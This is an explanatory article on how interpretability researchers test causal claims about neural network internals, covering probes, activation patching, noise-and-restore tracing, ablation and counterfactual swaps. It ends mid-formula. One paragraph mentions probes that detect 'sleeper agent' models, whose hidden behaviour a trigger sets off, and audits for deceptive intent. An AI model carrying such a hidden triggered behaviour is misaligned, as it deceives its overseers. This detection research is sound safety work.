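# Validating causal claims about neural network internals with counterfactual interventions

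## What is being claimed when a part of a network is said to cause an output?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's internal values and weights, whereas behavioural testing covers only inputs and outputs. Many of their findings are causal claims, such as that a particular layer supplies the country a question is about, or that a component makes the model refuse a request. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that such analysis offers stronger claims than other ways of explaining a network, but takes a lot of resources and often leaves gaps.

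To test a causal claim, a researcher changes an internal value and observes the output. Some tests damage the value and measure what the model loses. Others replace it with a different meaningful value and check whether a particular new output appears. "This part causes that output" can mean several things, and how much either kind of test proves depends on which one the researcher is claiming.

### From a prompt to the next word

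Most of this work concerns language models that use the transformer architecture. The most common variant learns by predicting the next word from the words before it (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model continues with "Paris".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. This example treats each of the five words as one token, although a real model may split "Eiffel" into pieces. The five lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list at each position, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes.

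Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At "in", it computes a weight for each token so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. If *h* is the stream that enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, attention produces *h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*), and the MLP layer produces *h′* + MLP(*h′*), which goes on to the next layer. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLP layers as often retrieving facts.

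After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the final position, "in", to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Since the next word depends only on the stream at "in", anything the model retrieves about the landmark at the position of "Tower" must reach "in" through an attention head by the last layer to affect that word.

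A site is a place where a researcher can intervene: the stream at one layer and position, the output of one head or MLP layer, or a single direction within an activation.

### What a trained probe leaves open

Suppose a researcher records a model's activation at the last word of each of several hundred landmark names and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each landmark's city from that activation. If the probe is 95 per cent accurate, the city can usually be predicted from the activation, but this does not establish that the model looks up the city at that site and uses it to answer.

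Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a disconnect between the probe and the original model. The probe establishes a correlation between an activation and a property, but does not show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or the probe may be detecting something else that correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity, and is accurate because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. A city probe could similarly rely on landmark names.

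A powerful enough classifier can also learn the task itself. The usual check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how far its accuracy falls short of the real probe's. That guards against a probe that would fit anything, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

A probe's accuracy on a set of activations does not show whether those activations affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

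Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap inside a single probe. They used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits an activation into separate features) to find the features that a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct weighted most. Of the probe's top 100 features, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

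The selection method partly explains the contrast, because the team chose the shared features for their influence on the output as well as their weight in the probe. The contrast also shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other. These results come from one preprint on one model, but the 6 per cent is still informative because it means the features that dominated the probe's reading had only a small effect on the model's answers.

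### Rerunning the model with one value changed

In an intervention, a researcher reruns the model with one internal value changed and lets everything after that point compute as usual. Statisticians write the resulting distribution of outputs *y* as *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), where the activation *h* is set to *h̃* regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. Setting the value stops it from depending on anything upstream in that run, so a change in the output must have come through that site. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because a researcher can repeat a run exactly and alter nothing else.

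Activation patching, the standard form, takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the Eiffel Tower:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
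3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the stored value from the clean run.

If the patched run outputs "Paris", the site is important for producing that answer. Repeating the patched run for every head or layer shows which sites are important. The base prompt is the one whose run the researcher alters, here the Colosseum prompt, and the source prompt is the one that supplies the replacement.

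The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. An activation in the middle of the Colosseum prompt can encode that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model keeps the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. Patching can't locate information that the two prompts share. Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of using a second landmark, which raises other problems.

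Terminology varies across papers. Zhang and Nanda treat "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms for activation patching, but many authors use "causal tracing" only for the version with noise.

### Matters, carries, uses

Suppose the site is the residual stream at "Tower" after some middle layer. A paper that calls this site causal may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that some change to the activation at the site changes the output. It would be false if the score for "Paris" never moved when a researcher overwrote the activation with zeros, an average or the value from any other prompt. The architecture guarantees that the claim is false for the stream at "Tower" after the last layer. No later attention head can carry it to "in", so changing it cannot affect the next word, although a probe might still read "Paris" from it accurately.

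It is also easy to show that a site matters, so the finding provides little information. Zeroing the stream at "Tower" destroys everything in it, and the model may stop predicting "Paris" because it no longer has the information that the sentence is about a place.

A more specific claim is that the site carries a particular variable, such as the city in which the landmark stands. Alternatively, the activation may hold only the landmark's name, and the model may compute the city elsewhere. The Louvre can help distinguish these possibilities because it shares a city with the Eiffel Tower but not a name. If a probe trained on other landmarks cannot place the Louvre in Paris, and does no better than chance on other new names, that is evidence against the claim that the site carries the city in any simple form. Even if a site does carry a variable, that does not guarantee that the site affects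 the output, as the counting models showed.

The strongest claim, which combines the other two, is that the model uses the city held at this site to compute its answer. This would be false if later layers took only the landmark's name from the site and ignored the city. Changing the city held there from Paris to Rome, while leaving the name alone, would then leave the answer at "Paris". If the model does use the city, the change should make the answer "Rome", so the claim would also be in doubt if the answer stopped being "Paris" but no definite answer replaced it.

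In the three runs on the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, moving the whole activation from one prompt to the other makes "Paris" appear. This shows that the site matters and carries information distinguishing the two landmarks. It does not show whether that information is the landmark's name or its city, because the exchange moves both. Separating the city from the name takes a more selective exchange, the counterfactual swap.

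Papers often fail to distinguish these levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, and argues that researchers often describe mere associations as if they were interventional or counterfactual findings. In its running example, refusal, researchers can't conclude "this layer computes refusal" from a correlation between an activation and refusing, or "this is *the* refusal mechanism" from a successful intervention.

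Philosophers have restricted the word "represents" in a similar way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when an activation represents a property. One is that the system uses the information in the activation to perform its task. Another is that the activation could, in principle, be wrong about the property. For example, an activation that held "Rome" when the prompt named the Eiffel Tower would be wrong, and a model that used it would make a predictable mistake. The 2025 paper rejects the requirement about error, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

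### Necessary, sufficient, and by what measure

A site is necessary for an answer if the model stops giving the answer when a researcher removes or replaces the site's activation. It is sufficient if restoring that activation alone brings the answer back in a run that had lost it. Heimersheim and Nanda match each property to a direction of patching. Patching a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests necessity, and patching an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run tests sufficiency.

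Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Suppose two heads each copy the city to "in", and either copy is enough to produce "Paris". Restoring one head brings back the answer, but removing only one doesn't change it, so both heads look unnecessary. Now suppose the answer needs both the landmark from one site and the relation "is in" from another. Removing either one destroys the answer, but whether restoring one is sufficient depends on what the corrupted prompt leaves intact. If that prompt changed both, restoring either alone doesn't bring the answer back. If it changed only the landmark, the relation is already intact, so restoring the landmark site brings the answer back and that site looks sufficient.

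Real models contain backups too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components compensated for about 70 per cent of the effect of a disabled component, so the measured loss was less than a third of its normal contribution. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a site does not contribute to the output. Even when a site passes both tests, researchers may not know which variable it carries.

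Both tests need a measure of how far the answer has gone or come back. Probability is the obvious one. The alternative is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". With invented numbers, and pretending that these are the only two words in the vocabulary:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
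| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Patched at site A | 12 | 14 | −2 | 11.9% |
| Patched at site B | 14 | 14 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Patched at site C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50.0% |

Site B raises the logit of "Paris" by twice as much as site A, but gains nearly five times as much probability, simply because probabilities move fastest near the halfway mark. Components add their contributions to the residual stream, and the logits follow the stream almost linearly, so the logit difference gives a fairer account of what each site contributed. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run 1:

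(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Site A scores (−2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.25, and site B scores 0.5. The same score measures necessity when the patch is reversed. If putting a Colosseum activation into the clean run cuts that run's difference from 4 to 1, the score falls from 1 to (1 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.625, a loss of 0.375.

Site C also scores 0.5, but the patch only lowered the logit for "Rome" to the level of "Paris" and left "Paris" unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda, who trust the logit difference more than any other measure, warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the individual logits as well. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the probability of "Paris" might also reveal the problem, since other words could take up the probability that "Rome" had lost.

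### Where the strongest claim is needed

For some applications, a correlation is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99 per cent (50 is guessing). It can serve as an alarm without any account of the mechanism, as long as the correlation holds.

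Model editing is more likely to fail if the causal claim is wrong. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an editor rewrites weights at the site where the fact is supposedly stored. If the model only passes the landmark's name through that site, the edit may fail or disturb everything else the model can say about the tower. A safety audit that clears a model because it finds no deceptive intent at some site assumes that deceptive behaviour would have to run through that site. Steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push behaviour one way, can succeed even if the causal claim is false. Barez and colleagues caution that the vector may shift several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

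## What does a noise-and-restore test show?

In a noise-and-restore test, or causal tracing, researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the prompt's subject, restore the original activation at one site, and measure how much of the original answer returns. This requires only one prompt, whereas patching between two landmarks requires a second prompt that differs from the first only in its subject. Noise-and-restore is one kind of degradation test, in which researchers damage or remove internal information and measure how far the output disappears or recovers.

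Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, recalls facts. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall the facts at the last token of the subject's name. Later experiments have changed how much of that conclusion the method can support.

### Three runs and two subtractions

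Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. For each fact they carry out the three runs of activation patching, with noise in place of a second prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the words stay the same, but the researchers add random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the lists of numbers that the model looks up for them) before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model loses much of its information about which landmark the sentence names.
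3. In the restored run, the model starts from the noisy embeddings again, but the researchers overwrite its state at one token and one layer with the stored clean state. The rest of the damage stays in place.

Two subtractions turn these runs into scores:

total effect = *P*(Seattle | clean) − *P*(Seattle | corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = *P*(Seattle | corrupted, state restored) − *P*(Seattle | corrupted)

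The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's influence on an outcome among the intermediate steps it passes through. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) plots results for a similar prompt, where noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The total effect is the difference, 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 per cent of the total.

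Meng and colleagues averaged both quantities over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. Noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states recovered a large part of this effect in two places. The first, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model computes its output there, and restoring the very last state recovers the whole effect by construction. The second, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, was a discovery. Restoring the state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

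To find out which components were responsible, the team restored only the outputs of MLP layers, or only those of attention layers. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so the team restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

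To test how a restored state affects the answer, they also restored a clean state at the last subject token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a state then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. An early state therefore seems to influence the answer through the middle MLP layers, while a state above those layers can influence it without them.

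From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and retrieve what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. The averages were similar for the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

Some individual facts did not fit the general pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the first word triggered the lookup of the manufacturer. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" seemed to determine the answer, which looks more like guessing from the title than recalling a fact about her.

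### What ablation removes, and what it adds

In an ablation, the researcher removes a site's contribution and measures how much worse the model does. The network still needs some value at that site, and the choice of value affects the result. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt performance. The replacement deletes information about the prompt that later layers would have used, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. If a head normally carries "Paris" and the researcher substitutes its value from a prompt about Rome, later layers lose the right city and also receive a wrong one. An unusual value, such as all zeros, can push later layers into states that never occurred in training, which may worsen the output for reasons unrelated to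 the city.

Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

*â* = the value *a* that minimises E[ *L*( *M*(*x*; site := *a*), *M*(*x*) ) ]

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output for a prompt *x*, *M*(*x*; site := *a*) is its output with the site set to *a*, *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the prompts of a task. The optimal constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any of them. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. This includes a randomly chosen replacement, because its expected damage is an average over constants and cannot be lower than that of the best one. Zeroing a site removes the same information as the optimal constant, so if zeroing does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

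Li and Janson compared the methods by testing GPT-2 small on a much-studied name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". The table's last column gives the loss under the optimal constant as a share of the loss under each method, for the median attention head or MLP layer.

| Method | Value put at the site | What it removes | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss |
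|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Everything, including whatever the site contributes to every prompt | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | The site's average over the task's prompts | Whatever sets this prompt apart from the average | 33.0% |
| Resample ablation | The site's value on another prompt, picked at random | This prompt's information, but it adds the other prompt's | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual ablation | The site's value on a matched prompt with different names | Only what differs between the two prompts | 88.9% |
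| Optimal ablation | The least harmful constant | All information about the prompt, with as little spoofing as possible | 100% |

For a typical component, the zeros themselves caused almost nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing, and the missing information caused only about a tenth. The drop in performance after zeroing a head therefore overstates how much the head's information matters to the answer.

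The Gaussian noise used in causal tracing is only a partial ablation, because the researcher adds it to the original embedding. The damaged embedding still depends on the subject's name and may retain some information about it. Li and Janson reran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the subject's embeddings. Across the facts they tested, the correct answer's average probability was 30.6 per cent in the clean run, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant.

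They then restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time, and measured the share of the lost probability that returned. Peak recovery was 42.6 per cent with the constant and 20.2 per cent with noise. In the windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The higher peak is partly due to the method, because they fitted the constant for each site to maximise recovery (on 60 per cent of the facts, with the rest held out for testing). That fitting would not explain the lower recovery in the middle layers. Noise appears to make almost every layer look slightly important, which makes it harder to identify the layers that matter.

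### Noise against a similar subject

A researcher can also corrupt the prompt by replacing its subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda tested whether this leads to the same conclusions as adding noise. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, matched in token count but with different answers, and traced the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL with both kinds of corruption. They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but hardly at all with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

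That peak is a large part of the evidence for the middle MLP layers, so it matters that the peak depends on the type of corruption. Some of the gap may arise because noise can destroy the information that the subject is a landmark, while replacing one landmark with another preserves it. A site that restores this information will score well after noise and poorly after replacement, though it may have nothing to do with the particular city.

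The 2022 study's choice to restore several MLP layers together also favoured its conclusion. This produced higher peaks than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peaks were 1.4 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, or the restored block may keep corrupted information from flowing through. Either way, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole window, so it can't be assigned to any single layer.

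The other choice was to measure probability. With noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

In the name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by substituting the other name. They then restored one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. They could compare the results with earlier research that had worked out by hand which heads of GPT-2 small perform this task. Both corruptions missed important heads, though not the same ones. Measured by probability, replacement detected one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of the two heads that register the repeated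 name, and replacement detected neither.

The two corruptions disagreed more on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They picked out mostly different heads. The heads found with replacement largely matched earlier work on the task, while those found with noise were scattered.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states it never enters on ordinary text. They looked inside the name-completion task for signs of this:

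- The heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After replacement they kept the same pattern with the names exchanged. After noise they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21.
- The copying heads depend on an earlier group of heads to tell them apart from the repeated name. Restoring that group after replacement brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise, the same restoration reached only 0.49.
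- One head that normally helps by marking the repetition appeared to hurt performance after noise.

The failed restoration is the most troubling of these for anyone who uses a trace to locate important sites. The clean activations were restored, but the damaged copying heads could not use them normally. A site may therefore score low after noise because of damage elsewhere in the network, and it may still matter on ordinary prompts.

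Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result. They recommend replacement whenever a suitable prompt exists, and noise when no comparable subject has the right number of tokens.

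### Whether a trace tells an editor where to work

Meng and colleagues also had evidence from model editing. If the middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change those facts. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), does this well. It treats one MLP weight matrix as a lookup table that maps a subject to information about it, then makes a small change to the matrix so that the same subject retrieves a new object.

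Successful edits of this kind support the tracing result only if they work better where the tracing effect is stronger. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to insert a false object at each of several layers. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 per cent.

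ROME scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation between facts for a trace to explain, which somewhat weakens the headline figures. However, the team repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, yet the trace never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

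The trace helped most in a task that copied the tracing set-up, where the editor had to make the model give the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

The finding refutes the seemingly obvious inference that the layer to edit is the one where a fact traces most strongly. It also means that successful edits provide little support for the trace. Because edits succeed at nearly every layer, including layers where the trace shows little effect, we would expect them to succeed at the traced layer whether or not the fact is stored there.

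The trace could still be accurate about where information travels during a normal run. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. The model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, and a strong enough edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. They add that tracing helped to pick the token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere. Their experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

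### Experts and sources

Researchers still use noise and restoration in 2026, on newer architectures and on behaviour more complicated than recall. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many smaller networks (the experts) instead of one MLP, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the layer's output restores the sum of the selected experts' contributions, so a good score doesn't show which expert was responsible.

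In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) separated the sum into its terms. They added noise to the subject, restored activations at the last token of the prompt, and measured the logit difference between the true answer and one fixed false answer. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert, and another 128 to test them.

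In Qwen3-30B, which selects 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. A single expert accounted for 0.46 of that, about half. Restoring the same expert's contribution from a *different* fact changed the logit difference by −0.03, so the gain did not come simply from inserting any clean activation there. But restoring the expert never brought the true answer back to first place.

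The result was different in Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8 experts. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert the team had picked out in advance did worse than other active experts in the layer. The selected pair together did better than randomly drawn pairs. A layer that passes the test may thus contain either one expert with a distinct role or a group whose contributions only make sense together. The team used a single draw of noise for each fact and restored only the last token of the prompt, so they did not test the subject-token site from 2022.

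Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, applied the test to how models weigh sources. In their prompts, four sources in a workplace discussion disagree about a number, such as a company's customer retention. One source describes its method and gives statistics that are either valid or impossible. One impossible example is a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent from a sample of 2,400. The models' estimates moved towards that source by similar amounts whether its statistics were valid or impossible, although most of the models could identify the impossible interval when they reviewed the claim alone.

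To trace the effect in Qwen 32B, the researchers added noise to the tokens that present the source's method and statistics. They then restored clean activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate this recovered. The presentation tokens mattered in the lower layers and the final position in the upper ones, much as in factual recall. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. When most of the other sources agreed with the one under study, the importance of its presentation fell almost to zero.

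Pradhan and Goley interpret the matching curves as a sign that the model processes valid and impossible statistics in the same way, but the curves alone are weak evidence for that. The two versions describe the method identically and differ only in a few numbers, while the noise covers the whole presentation. The test therefore mostly destroys and restores text that both versions share, so the curves would be similar even if the model handled the numbers differently.

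The team bases its case more on the estimates themselves and on probes that could not distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones in the full discussion. They ran the tracing with the model's written reasoning switched off and repeated it on a second model in only one of three subject areas.

### What a corrupted run measures

All these scores use the corrupted run as a baseline and treat it as the normal run with some information missing. But models can sometimes compensate for damage to their input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied cases in which a model still gives the right answer after part of its input is deleted, replaced or misspelt. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they then overwrote some of the numbers, the transformers often still predicted the right continuation. Five language models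 with 1 to 32 billion parameters also answered many damaged questions correctly.

Garg and Beck then ran the damaged input and restored clean activations at individual positions. At the first layer of a ten-layer network, restoring a damaged position changed the logit of the correct answer about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring an intact position had the larger effect, and restoring a damaged one did almost nothing. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position. Removing half or all of the attention heads in any one layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so the recovery did not depend on any single layer's heads.

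If something similar happens after noise, an indirect effect measures what a clean state adds to what the model has already rebuilt by that layer. A low score at the subject token in a high layer could mean that the information has moved to other tokens or that the model has recovered it from elsewhere, so the score doesn't show that the site never carried the information.

A landmark's name corrupted by noise is harder to reconstruct than a missing number in a sequence, because the words "is in downtown" give little clue that the name was "Space Needle". The correct answer still kept about 8.5 per cent probability in the 2022 experiments. Some of that may come from traces of the name that survived the noise, and some from the rest of the sentence, which makes any large city a reasonable guess.

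Garg and Beck also moved the state at the final position step by step from its clean value to its damaged one, and compared the output with a straight-line prediction from the clean state. The prediction held well over short distances for all inputs. Over the full distance, its error was several times as large for inputs where the model had failed to recover as for those where it had succeeded.

Noise-and-restore tests depend on failures of this kind, because there is nothing to restore if the noise leaves the answer intact. Meng and colleagues found that weaker noise produced total effects too small to work with, and Lu and colleagues kept only facts on which the noise did enough damage. Garg and Beck did not add Gaussian noise to a subject, so the comparison is uncertain. If it holds, the test operates where a model's response is least linear. The effects of restoring sites separately then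 need not add up to the effect of restoring them together, which would be consistent with the windows' inflated scores.

Still, a restoration succeeds only if it raises the probability of one token, "Seattle", specified in advance from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Indiscriminate disturbance would rarely raise the right token across many facts, and the mismatched patches in Qwen3 did not. When restoring one state at the last subject token recovers nearly half of the lost probability, we can reasonably conclude that the state carries information about this subject and that later layers can use it to produce this answer. As with the exchange of two landmarks, that information could be either the name or the city.

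The corrupted run, however, has no specific answer that a hypothesis could predict. Random noise does not turn the Space Needle into another landmark, and different draws of noise may lead to different words. Zhang and Nanda needed a second answer to compute a logit difference for their noise experiments, so they took one from the replacement prompts, such as "Rome" for "The Colosseum is in". A noise-and-restore test can show "Paris" becoming less likely and then recovering, but it cannot show the model switching to "Rome" because a researcher changed the city. Such a switch would be stronger evidence that the model uses the city to answer.

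## How does a counterfactual swap produce a predicted output?

In a counterfactual swap, a researcher replaces an activation, or part of it, with the value it would have if one stated fact about the input were different. Many papers call this an interchange intervention. Because the researcher knows what the alternative fact is, they can work out in advance which new answer the model should give.

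The prediction comes from a causal model of the task, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. This model is small enough to work through on paper. The experiment tests whether the network responds to the swap as the causal model does.

### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model completes simple sentences about countries by identifying the country, identifying which attribute the sentence calls for, and looking up the answer. As a causal model:

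answer = lookup(country, attribute)

To test whether a particular site holds the country, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a base prompt, "The capital of France is", which the model completes with "Paris", and a source prompt, "Most people in China speak", which it completes with "Mandarin".
2. Work through the causal model for the source prompt. The country is China and the attribute is language.
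3. Work through it for the base prompt, but set the country to China and leave the attribute as it was. Since lookup(China, capital) is Beijing, the predicted output is "Beijing".
4. Run the network on the source prompt and store the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country.
5. Run the network on the base prompt and overwrite the same part with the stored value.
6. Check whether the network's first choice is "Beijing".

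Each way in which the swap could go right or wrong leads to a different word:

| What the swap changed | Country | Attribute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | France | capital | Paris |
| Only the country | China | capital | **Beijing** |
| Only the attribute | France | language | French |
| Both, or the finished answer | China | language | Mandarin |

The fourth row is the reason for using two different questions. Late in the network, the activation at the final position mostly reflects the word the model is about to output. If the source prompt were "The capital of China is", moving that activation into the base run would change "Paris" to "Beijing" even though the activation held only a finished answer. The earlier swap between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum has this weakness because the answer to both prompts is a city. With a source prompt about language,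 copying its answer produces "Mandarin", which counts as a failure. The network can output "Beijing" only by combining something from the source run with the base prompt's request for a capital.

The design does not show what that something is. By the middle layers, a model may already have recalled several facts about China at the word "China", including its capital. The swap would then move "Beijing" along with the country, and later layers would select it because the base prompt calls for a capital. So the result would rule out copying the source's answer, but the site could still hold several facts about the country.

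### When a small causal model describes a large network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory behind such tests. We already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since we have all its weights and can compute any activation, but there are too many of these facts to make sense of. Causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model faithfully describes the network. Roughly, if we change a variable in the causal model and make the corresponding change in the network, the two must still agree.

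This requires a map from activations to variables. Geiger and colleagues show that we can build any such map with three operations: ignoring some activations, grouping several into one variable, and treating many numerical values as the same value of that variable. In the example, we would ignore most of the network and treat every vector that the site takes on for a prompt about China as the value "China".

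Different algorithms can give identical answers on ordinary inputs, so agreement on those inputs is not enough to show that a network uses a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if both pairs match or both pairs mismatch, and False otherwise. One algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same.

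Suppose the base input is a pair of triangles and a pair of squares. Both pairs match, so the output is True. The source input pairs a triangle with a square and a pentagon with a square. Both pairs mismatch, so the output is also True. If we transfer only the result for the second pair from source to base, the first pair matches and the second counts as a mismatch. The algorithm then outputs False, although it outputs True for both original inputs. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, and a network that had memorised them all would be just as accurate as one that ran the algorithm. But we would have no reason to expect a site in the memorising network where this swap reliably produced False.

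Strictly, a causal model either is an abstraction of a network or isn't, and trained networks seldom fit one perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[ *N*(*bᵢ*, *sᵢ*) = *H*(*bᵢ*, *sᵢ*) ]

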